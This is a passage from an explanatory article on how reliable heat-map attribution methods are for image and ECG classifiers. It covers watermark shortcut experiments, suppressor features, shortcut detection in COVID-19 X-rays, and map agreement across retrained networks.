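where $a_i$ is the absolute score of pixel $i$, averaged over the colour channels, $W$ is the set of 1,983 pixels that the watermark covers, and $D$ is the 16,384 pixels of the whole picture. A value of 1 means that the area gets an average share of importance, and 2 means that its pixels score twice the average. The highest possible value is about 8.3, when every other pixel scores zero.

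They considered four main explanations for a high value, each with a different prediction:

- **Informativeness:** the network learned that the watermark predicts the class, so the confounded networks should have the highest values.
- **Suppression:** the network uses the watermark to clean up the pixels underneath it, so the balanced networks should also have high values, well above those of the no-watermark networks.
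- **Novelty:** the watermark is unlike anything in the training data, so only the no-watermark networks should have high values.
- **Salience:** the watermark stands out in the picture, so the values should be high for every network.

### What the maps responded to

The first three columns of numbers below give the average RIW on cat pictures with the watermark. The last two give the percentage of the variation in RIW that two factors explain in a comparison of only the confounded and balanced networks.

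| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark | Explained by watermark in test picture | Explained by training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 67% | 3% |

On the same pictures without the watermark, the area scored close to 1 for every method and kind of network. With all three kinds of network included, the presence of the watermark still explained between 45% and 67% of the variation. An edge detector gave the watermarked area a score of 1.79 on the same cat pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow salient structure in the test picture and depend only a little on what the network learned, although they don't completely rule out informativeness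 and novelty.

The 3% figure makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes pictures without the watermark, where the training data could hardly make a difference. For LRP-αβ on watermarked cat pictures, the gap between confounded and balanced networks is 2.11 − 1.77 = 0.34. The published standard errors imply that individual pictures vary by about 0.35. The gap is therefore about one standard deviation, and it would explain nearly a fifth of the variation among those pictures. (The scores are averages over five networks, so maps from a single network would vary more.)

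Maps that highlight the watermark may be correct even for the no-watermark networks, which had never seen one in training. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test pictures, so the watermark must have changed their outputs, even though they never learned to use it as a cue. Including these networks also raises the share of variation that training explains to between 8% and 31%, depending on the method. This increase doesn't help detect shortcuts, because the networks that could not have learned the shortcut have the highest scores.

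Clark and colleagues also argue from the pictures without a watermark. In the confounded data, a missing watermark suggests a cat, so under the informativeness hypothesis they expected the empty area to score about as high as the watermarked one. It didn't, but this expectation is doubtful. A network could learn the shortcut with a ReLU unit that responds to the watermark and otherwise outputs zero. When the watermark is absent, this unit passes back no gradient, so even a faithful method would give the empty area no extra score.

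More seriously, the study discards the signs of the scores. A watermark that works as a shortcut should consistently count as evidence for "dog", whereas in a balanced network there is no reason for it to favour either class. Signed maps, which the horse study used, might therefore better distinguish the two kinds of network, as they did for integrated gradients in the 2018 randomisation tests.

Still, these qualifications don't help much when an engineer has only one network and doesn't know how it learned. An engineer who measures an RIW of 1.9 has no matching network trained on balanced data to compare it with, and the watermark would be clearly visible in the map whether or not the network relied on it.

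### Inverted colours and brighter pictures

Images normally store black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed these values and repeated the experiment. The images contained the same information, and the newly trained networks were as accurate as before and as dependent on the shortcut. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. The same happened with integrated gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark higher scores.

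As in the randomisation tests, the likely reason is that integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the average gradient by the input. A bright watermark pixel might have the value 0.9 in the normal encoding and 0.1 in the reversed one. If the average gradient has a size of 1 in both cases, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Reversing the encoding changes the baseline from a black picture to a white one, so the two maps make different comparisons. But most people who look at a heat map aren't thinking about the baseline, and with the reversed encoding they could easily overlook a watermark that the network relies on.

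This result also suggests that "salience" is a slightly misleading name for the cause, because the watermark is equally conspicuous to a viewer in both encodings. For three of the five methods, the cause seems to be large numerical values in the watermark's pixels.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the brightness of whole pictures. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as three channels for hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline version, they gave all pictures the same distribution of lightness. The networks trained on the confounded version learned to use brightness even more strongly than the watermark, with an AUROC of 0.97 on confounded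 test data and 0.64 on balanced data.

Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. One would expect this if the methods mostly reflect the size of the stored numbers, since darkening and brightening were equally common in training. Deconvolution did better, giving the lightness channel extra importance in both dark and bright pictures when the network was confounded and showing no noticeable difference for the balanced and baseline networks. But it did badly in the watermark experiment, so this result isn't enough to recommend it.

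Both experiments used two-class networks with only three convolutional layers and ran the attribution methods with default settings. The network in the horse study was larger and had been pretrained on ImageNet. The five methods tested did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, both of which did comparatively well in tests with randomised weights. The results show that a classifier hasn't necessarily learned to use a feature that a heat map highlights, but they don't establish how often this happens with large modern classifiers.

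### Features that help a model without predicting the label

Suppression, one of the four explanations above, complicates attribution even when the map correctly describes the model. A suppressor is an input feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another feature. A translucent watermark could be a suppressor, because a network that detects it can correct for its effect on the pixels underneath.

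Suppose a model has to predict $y$ from two measurements,

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $d$ is a disturbance independent of $y$. If $y = 3$ and $d = 5$, the model receives $x_1 = 8$ and $x_2 = 5$. The best linear model subtracts the second from the first and gets exactly 3, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But $x_2$ on its own says nothing about $y$, and someone who had only $x_2$ could do no better than guess.

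The gradient gives the scores $(1, -1)$. Gradient times input gives $(8, -5)$, as does integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. All three methods mark $x_2$ as important, so a reader might conclude that it predicts $y$. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) introduces non-linear image problems to measure such false positives, so the concern is not limited to linear models.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014, in work on brain recordings. It converts the weights $w$ into a pattern $a$, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* gives in a form equivalent, for a single output, to

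$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{var}(\hat{s})}, \qquad \hat{s} = w^\top x,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and $\hat{s}$ is the model's output. Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one input and the output, divided by the variance of the output. If $y$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 4, then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

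The output equals $y$, so its variance is 1 and the pattern is $(1, 0)$, with 0 for the suppressor. This is useful to neuroscientists who want to map brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder may give weight to places in the brain with no relevant signal, to cancel noise that they share with other places. A brain map of the raw weights would then point to the wrong regions.

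One objection is that the model does use $x_2$. Increasing $x_2$ by 1 while keeping $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by 1, so a map that gives $x_2$ a score of zero is not faithful to the model. The pattern can also give a high score to an input that the model ignores. For example, a model with weights $(1, 0)$ ignores $x_2$, but the covariances of the two inputs with its output are 5 and 4, and the output's variance is 5, so the pattern is $(1, 0.8)$.

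The objection seems correct if the map is supposed to be faithful. For the best linear model, the pattern depends only on each input's covariance with $y$, which one can compute without training a model. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)* makes a similar point about classification, where the pattern is equivalent to the plain difference between the two classes. The pattern therefore shows which inputs vary with the target or the model's output, while the weights show which inputs the model uses.

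Clark and colleagues want attribution to mark only features associated with the target, because their goal is to find shortcuts. They point out that a network which uses the watermark only to remove its effects may not need fixing, and that trying to fix it could make it less accurate. The balanced networks, for instance, do just as well on pictures without a watermark. However, an engineer may also want to know what happens when an input fails, and a map that leaves out that input does not show that its failure matters. In the example above, if the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and always reads 0, the output becomes $y + d$, and the error has four times the variance of the signal.

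The two goals also conflict when researchers evaluate attribution methods. Deleting $x_2$ ruins the prediction, so a deletion test gives high scores to methods that mark suppressors. This is reasonable for a test of faithfulness, but a high score doesn't mean that the marked features predict the label.

Suppression probably wasn't the main reason for the high scores in the cat and dog experiment. The no-watermark networks could not have learned to subtract a watermark, yet their heat maps gave it the most importance.

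### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in the experiments so far, an engineer checking a new classifier usually doesn't know where the shortcut is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. They trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, each associated with a single class.

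They verified this reliance by adding the signal to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the associated class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for any of the three signals. Their normal networks have an advantage over the no-watermark networks of 2026 because the researchers checked directly that the signal rarely changed how the normal networks classified pictures.

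For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the researchers used structural similarity (SSIM) to compare each map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. Depending on the attribution method, the average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the networks that used the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the normal ones. The maps reflect the difference between the networks, but they also mark the tag fairly strongly when the network ignores it. Guided Backpropagation had the highest similarity in both cases, which fits its tendency to draw whatever structure is visible. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on the blurred background, a shortcut with no distinct object to highlight.

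They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about such signals. The maps made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

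Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that heat maps are uninformative about unknown shortcuts. They show that the similarity measures are hard to interpret, since synthetic heat maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all three main measures. As an alternative, they trained 200 networks on simple drawings, 100 with a shortcut and 100 without it, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it.

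On maps from networks it hadn't seen, this classifier was right 80% of the time when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was random noise over the whole picture. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was still right 84% to 90% of the time on maps of pictures that belonged to the class associated with the artefact but didn't contain it. So the maps contain a good deal of information about what the network has learned, although Cardozo and colleagues note that people often can't see it.

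This is compatible with the 2026 results because RIW reduces a map to the average importance of one area, while a trained classifier can use the whole pattern. But the classifier had learned from 140 networks whose shortcut the researchers already knew, and an engineer facing an unknown shortcut has no such collection. The experiment shows that the maps contain the information, but not how to extract it without knowing what to look for.

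In a more encouraging example from the horse study, heat maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to a shortcut they hadn't suspected. They also grouped large numbers of maps by similarity and inspected the groups, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. One group of the neural network's maps for aeroplanes highlighted the borders of the pictures. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut. They had missed it when they looked through the maps one at a time. A plain blue border contains hardly any edges, so the maps' tendency to highlight visible structure doesn't easily explain why they marked it.

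### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

During the pandemic, many groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used explanation methods to argue that recent systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. They attributed this to how researchers assembled the training data. For example, if the positive and negative X-rays come from different sources, any difference between the sources can predict the label, including text markers and image processing.

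DeGrave and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about explanation methods than Adebayo and colleagues do, but they had more evidence. Participants in the user study had only a classifier's predictions and explanations. DeGrave and colleagues could also examine how the datasets were assembled and test the systems on X-rays from other hospitals, where the systems failed. That evidence matters because a map may highlight a high-contrast feature, such as a bright marker on a dark X-ray, even when the network ignores it.

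A drop in accuracy on external data from a new hospital shows that something the network relied on did not carry over, but it doesn't show what, and the hospital may also have different patients or equipment. If accuracy holds up, the network may still be using a shortcut that is present in the new data too. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that good performance on external data is not enough to show that a system relies on medically relevant signs.

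One can also look for shortcuts in the data without heat maps. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers built "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detective can separate the COVID-positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones better than chance, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a particular classifier uses it, one would still have to change the sharpness or contrast of the test images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

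## Repeating heat maps across inputs, training runs and architectures

A single heat map comes from one run of one method on one network, so it doesn't show how much would change if someone repeated the work. Researchers have repeated it in four main ways, listed here from the smallest change to the largest:

| What changes | Example | What disagreement between the maps can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Only the method's random choices | Run SmoothGrad twice with different noise | The method used too few samples |
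| The input, slightly | Add a faint pattern to the image | The method responds to something irrelevant, or the network really behaves differently nearby |
| The training run | Retrain with a new seed | The method is unstable, or the networks rely on different parts of the image |
| The architecture | Replace an Inception network with a DenseNet | The networks rely on different parts of the image, or the method works differently on the two architectures |

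When only the method's random choices change, any disagreement between maps must come from the method. Every other kind of repetition may also change something a faithful map should respond to, so low agreement is harder to interpret.

### Rerunning the method on the same network

LIME, a popular attribution method, hides random parts of the input many times, records the network's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. Its scores therefore depend partly on which parts it happened to hide. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), a framework for evaluating maps of what makes a network uncertain, measures this kind of variation by recomputing the map $M$ times with new seeds and averaging the similarity to the original:

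$$\text{repeatability}(x,u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}(u, u^m).$$

Here $u$ is the map for input $x$, $u^m$ is the map from rerun $m$, and the similarity is the cosine or the Spearman correlation.

Sampling noise is usually easy to reduce. If a map is the average of $N$ independent samples, the variance of its noise is proportional to $1/N$, so taking four times as many samples halves the typical error.

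The plain gradient and Grad-CAM don't sample anything, so they produce the same map every time, apart from rounding.

### Shifting the input without changing the calculation

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a way to change the numbers in the input while leaving the network's calculation the same. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the bias of each unit in the first layer to compensate:

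$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m.$$

The two changes cancel, so every unit takes the same value as before. For example, suppose a linear network has weights $(2,1)$ and no bias, and one shifts its inputs by $(2,0)$ and lowers the bias by 4:

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Output | 2 + 3 = 5 | 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (6, 3) |

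Gradient times input ranks the second feature higher before the shift and the first feature higher afterwards, although the network is doing the same thing.

Kindermans and colleagues compared heat maps from two MNIST digit classifiers, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks differed only in their biases, which were adjusted for the shift, and both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline gave identical maps, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits.

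One reply to the criticism, suggested by that last result, is that the shift changes what a baseline of zero means. In the example, an input of $(0,0)$ to the shifted network corresponds to $(-2,0)$ in the original one. The original input $(1,3)$ is 3 higher than $(-2,0)$ in both features, and multiplying these differences by the weights gives $(6,3)$. Both maps are therefore correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. Moving the baseline to $(2,0)$ along with the data returns the scores to $(2,3)$.

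Kindermans and colleagues agree that the baseline determines the result, but they don't think this solves the problem. They also shifted the digits by an image of a checkered box, and the boxes appeared in the integrated-gradients maps even with a black baseline, since a uniform image cannot compensate for a patterned shift. Adding the same pattern to the baseline could correct this, but an analyst has to know what the preprocessing did to choose the right baseline. Many image classifiers, for example, receive normalised pixels, for which zero means average brightness instead of black.

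The two networks in this test perform the same calculation, so a difference between their maps can only come from the method or its baseline. This doesn't hold for most other changes to the input.

### Small perturbations that change the map

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani and colleagues found tiny changes to an image that alter its map but not its predicted label. They did this for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a baseline input. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) explains that an ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, while an attack on the map moves it along the boundary. In a test on 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the map fastest could be perpendicular to the one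 that changed the prediction fastest.

Dombrowski and others could change a heat map arbitrarily without changing the network's output. They traced this to sharp bends in the output as a function of the input, and found that smoothing the ReLUs before computing a map made the map harder to manipulate.

Many people took these results as evidence against the attribution methods. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) gives a general argument for this view, which is that an explanation can only be valid around an input if it stays roughly constant nearby. But a simple function shows that a faithful map can change abruptly. Let

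$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(1.00, 0.99)$ the output is 1.00 and the gradient is $(1,0)$. At $(0.99, 1.00)$ the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is $(0,1)$. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero switches in the same way. Both maps are correct, because the output depends only on the larger input. A method that gave both points the same map would be more stable but less faithful to the function at each point.

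Ghorbani and colleagues also say that their attacks don't show the interpretation methods to be broken, since the network itself may be fragile. A map of one image may not hold even for a nearly identical image, so it isn't enough to conclude that the network relies on $x_1$ in general.

These attacks also test the worst case, which matters if, for example, a company wants to show an auditor a harmless-looking map. They don't measure how much maps vary by accident. Later studies measured this by retraining the networks and found large differences without any attacker.

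### Two diseases on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two public collections of chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. One collection contains 10,675 images, some showing a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other contains 14,863, some showing signs of pneumonia. The methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

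The researchers asked four questions about each method:

- **Localisation:** do its maps overlap with the areas that experts marked as diseased?
- **Weight randomisation:** do the maps change when the network's weights are random?
- **Repeatability:** do two separately trained Inception v3 networks give similar maps?
- **Reproducibility:** do an Inception v3 network and a DenseNet-121 give similar maps?

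They scored localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which treats each pixel's importance as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the marked area. A perfect map scores 1. They used structural similarity (SSIM) for the other tests. For comparison, they trained networks specifically to find the diseased areas, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
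|---|---|---|
| Localisation: XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Localisation: average of the experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Localisation: network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Repeatability: XRAI (best method) | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| Repeatability: SmoothGrad (worst method) | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Repeatability: network trained to localise | 0.976 | 0.802 |
| Reproducibility: XRAI (best method) | 0.487 | 0.754 |
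| Reproducibility: worst method | 0.169 (gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |

XRAI was the best method for localisation, repeatability and reproducibility on both collections, but it failed the weight test on both because its maps for a fully randomised network were still too similar to the originals. Some of its good results may therefore come from the X-ray itself. XRAI adds up scores over regions of the image. If those regions follow visible boundaries, such as the edge of a lung, two networks will produce similar-looking maps even when they have learned different things.

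Guided Backpropagation passed the weight test on both collections, although it had failed the original version in 2018. This may be because Arun and colleagues used a different threshold for passing. They set each method's threshold at the average similarity of 50 random pairs of its maps from different X-rays. Chest X-rays resemble one another, so a method that produces much the same map for every patient gets a high threshold and can pass easily. A method with noisy maps gets a low threshold, which may be why the plain gradient failed on the pneumothorax images.

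The comparison with the U-Net is also weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it seems. A correct pneumothorax mask is almost entirely blank, and SSIM gives two nearly blank images a high score even if they mark different spots as diseased. The U-Nets had also learned from the same expert markings, so they had been trained to produce similar masks.

The study's main weakness is that its repeatability figures come from a single pair of Inception networks for each disease, and its reproducibility figures come from no more than a few networks. Testing the same networks on a thousand images gives a precise measure of how those networks differ, but doesn't show how much another pair would differ. On the pneumothorax images, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients agreed better between architectures than within one, which surprised the researchers. With so few networks, this result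 could easily be due to chance.

The similarity measure may matter here too. An earlier version of the work, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), used rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps across architectures.

### What overlap with radiologists' markings measures

Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with human experts on ten findings in chest X-rays. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, every method located the findings less accurately than radiologists did, and the researchers concluded that heat maps aren't yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions. Du, Jena and colleagues (2025) explain in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* that this kind of scoring keeps only the map's strongest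 area and divides its overlap with the radiologist's marking by the total area the two cover.

This score measures whether the map highlights the disease, which shows whether the map is faithful only if the network relies on the disease. Arun and colleagues mention that a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), reveals the diagnosis but lies mostly outside the marked area. If a network relies entirely on the tube, a faithful map highlights the tube and scores near zero. A map that wrongly highlights the collapsed lung gets a high score, and a doctor who sees it will trust a network that can only recognise patients who are already being treated.

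A map can overlap closely with the experts' boxes even if it comes from a poor network or uses no network at all. On the pneumonia images, the average of all the experts' boxes, which is the same for every patient, located the disease better than seven of the eight methods. For SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients, maps of the randomised network overlapped with the boxes more than maps of the trained network did.

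Low resolution can also cause low overlap, and Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarseness of some maps contributed to their result. When a heat map of 14 by 14 cells is stretched over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell is roughly 143 pixels wide, so the map can't outline anything smaller.

Overlap is still the right measure when the software is meant to show a doctor where the disease is. For that purpose, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to localise the disease directly, which worked better than any heat map in their tests.

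### Twenty glaucoma networks

Two later medical studies trained many more networks. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) used 739 photographs of the optic nerve head, 363 of them from eyes with glaucoma. They set aside 148 photographs for testing and divided the rest into five parts. They trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures (VGG19, ResNet50, Inception v3 and Xception), leaving out a different part for each of the five.

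The researchers divided each picture into seven regions, six sectors of the optic disc plus the background, rather than comparing individual pixels. They took the pixels above 75% of the map's maximum and scored each region by the share of those pixels that fell inside it. Seven scores for each of the 148 test pictures gave 1,036 numbers per network, which they compared by rank correlation.

The researchers began with nine attribution methods. All nine passed a weight test, in which maps from trained and random networks had correlations of at most about 0.25. The researchers then retrained the networks after changing half of the labels, and discarded Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM because their maps changed too little. For the remaining seven methods, maps from the five networks of the same architecture agreed poorly. The median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19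 and Inception v3, and somewhat higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Between architectures, the average correlation was around 0.125, and some correlations were negative.

So two VGG19 networks trained for the same task often agreed no better than a trained network might agree with a random one. Some of the disagreement may come from the threshold, since a sector can lose its whole score when its pixels drop from 76% to 74% of the maximum. Any two of the five networks also shared only three quarters of their training pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of different data from the effect of random choices in training.

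Sigut and colleagues warn against treating high agreement as a sign of a better method. If several areas of the picture contain the same information about the disease, two equally accurate networks may learn to use different areas, and a faithful method should then give different maps. The researchers don't test whether this happened, so their results could reflect either faithful maps of different networks or unreliable maps of similar ones.

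### Ninety networks for heartbeats

In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) retrained networks without changing the data. They collected 873,710 electrocardiograms from 192,257 patients, reduced each recording to one representative heartbeat (a "median beat"), and chose nine diagnostic classes, such as atrial fibrillation. For each class they trained ten networks on the same recordings with different initial weights, giving 90 networks of a single architecture. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every class. The researchers then applied 12 attribution methods to a test set of 1,351 recordings from 250 other patients, and computed more than 1.5 million maps.

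The agreement between networks trained for the same class depended strongly on the method. The average correlation was 0.82 for SmoothGrad and 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, while most methods were between 0.41 and 0.65. For Grad-CAM the standard deviation was 0.39, so its maps agreed well in some cases and hardly at all in others. Even for sinus rhythm, the normal heartbeat, where the researchers expected only a few relevant segments, the average over all methods was just 0.57. (They smoothed the maps before comparing them, so the raw maps may agree less.)

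SmoothGrad had the most repeatable maps and also did best in a perturbation test. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring 30% of each recording with values interpolated from neighbouring points, plus some noise. The AUROC fell to about 0.50 (chance) with SmoothGrad, to about 0.65 with the gradient, gradient times input and DeepLiftSHAP, and only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

But SmoothGrad did less well when the researchers randomised the weights of a network trained to detect atrial fibrillation. The correlation between the new and original maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad, the gradient or Guided Backpropagation.

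The shape of the recordings could explain all three results. Median beats look broadly alike, with a tall, steep spike where the heart's main chambers contract. If a method always marked the spike, its maps would agree between networks and partly survive weight randomisation, and destroying the spike would ruin most diagnoses. Alternatively, SmoothGrad may average away noise and find what the networks use. One could test this by scoring each point in a recording by the steepness there, without any network, and running the resulting map through the same tests. If it did about as well as SmoothGrad, the good results would be much weaker evidence that SmoothGrad finds what the networks use.

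Agreement after retraining isn't always low. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that rate how authentic images look, trained ten networks per architecture and found highly consistent Grad-CAM maps within each architecture. Its LIME maps correlated at about 0.85. However, LIME usually divides an image into patches along visible boundaries before querying the network, which tends to make its maps look alike, as it does for XRAI.

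### Dividing up the variance

A correlation between retrained networks mixes differences between the networks with noise from the method. One can separate them by treating the map from run $r$ on network $m$ as a sum of three parts,

$$S_{m,r} = A + B_m + E_{m,r},$$

where $A$ is the pattern that all trained networks share for this input, $B_m$ is specific to network $m$, and $E_{m,r}$ is the noise from one run of the method. Suppose the parts are uncorrelated and, of a total variance of 1 across the pixels, $A$ accounts for 0.4, $B$ for 0.4 and $E$ for 0.2.

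Two runs on the same network share $A$ and $B$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{0.4+0.4}{1} = 0.8.$$

Maps of two retrained networks share only $A$, so their correlation is 0.4. This figure does not by itself show that the method is unreliable, since method noise makes up just a fifth of the variance. Removing the noise completely by averaging many runs of the method would raise the correlation between networks only to $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.

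Suppose that $B$ is zero and the noise is 0.6. Retrained networks still correlate at 0.4, but so do two runs of the method on the same network. The method is much too noisy, and there is no sign that the networks differ. A study that reports only the correlation after retraining can't distinguish this case from the previous one.

For methods without sampling, $E$ is zero and $B$ contains everything that isn't shared. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 ResNet18 networks on photographs of ten kinds of object, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, and computed the plain gradient for each. For every photograph, they divided the size of the average map by the size of the typical deviation from it. The average ratio was 0.59, so the deviations were about 70% larger than the part that the networks had in common. If the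 deviations are independent, the maps of two networks have a cosine similarity of only about $0.59^2/(1+0.59^2) \approx 0.26$. In a picture of a golf ball that the researchers picked as an extreme case, the area that one network's map highlighted had almost no overlap with the average.

Different initial weights explain only part of this. In a separate comparison, the ratio was 0.69 when the networks' initial weights varied and 0.83 when all networks shared them. By that measure, fixing the initial weights removed about 30% of the noise variance relative to the signal. The rest came from other random choices, such as the order of the training images. SmoothGrad, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods also varied between networks, but Grad-CAM at the top layer varied less.

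Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of tens of networks. In the variance example, averaging over 30 networks reduces the unshared variance from 0.6 to 0.02, so two such averages would correlate at $0.4/0.42 \approx 0.95$. This is useful for a scientist who trains networks in order to learn which parts of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will grow. Averaging is the wrong remedy for an engineer who has to check one particular classifier before a hospital uses it, because $B_m$, which Woerl and colleagues call noise, may contain a shortcut that only this classifier learned.

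*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) summarises the maps more coarsely, scoring regions instead of pixels, and correlates the scores of differently trained models. These correlations were stable when the researchers retrained the models with new seeds, even though attribution maps are known to vary between seeds. But coarser scores don't guarantee stability, since the glaucoma study found low agreement between sectors as well.

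### A design that separates networks from methods

Separating these sources of variation requires several networks per architecture, trained on the same data with different seeds, and at least two runs of any method that uses random sampling. Ten networks, as in the heartbeat study, give 45 pairs to compare, but the pairs share networks, so the uncertainty still depends on the number of networks. The average correlation between runs on one network shows how much noise the method adds, and the drop from there to the correlation between retrained networks shows how much variation is specific to a network. A further drop between architectures can have a technical cause, such as Grad-CAM's resolution, which depends on the size of the last convolutional layer.

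Comparing several attribution methods helps show whether a bias in the maps comes from the model or the method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines why attribution maps of text favour certain words and positions, using ten models that its authors fine-tuned with different seeds. If a bias came only from the model, every method should show it on that model. The methods differed, which indicates that at least some of them add biases of their own.

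These comparisons don't detect a method that merely copies the input. An edge detector's maps have a correlation of 1 between runs, between retrained networks and between architectures, so all of their variance would count as shared in the variance example. The design therefore also needs networks with random weights. Suppose maps of two trained networks correlate at 0.40, and maps of a trained and a random network at 0.35. If the parts add up as before, only about 0.05 of the variance reflects something the trained networks learned in common. The other 0.35 of the shared variance comes from the input or the architecture, so it isn't evidence of learning, though that doesn't make it wrong.

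Similar maps don't show that two networks compute in the same way, either. *Playing the network backward* traced the paths by which networks reach an output, and compared both the paths and the maps before and after randomising the weights. Across images, map similarity was almost unrelated to path similarity, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

The hardest part is to find out whether the network-specific differences in the maps are real. One way is to edit the picture. Suppose the map of network 1 marks region P, and the map of network 2 marks region Q. The experimenter blurs each region in turn and records how far each network's confidence falls. Real differences might look like this (the numbers are invented):

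| | Blur region P | Blur region Q |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Network 2 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
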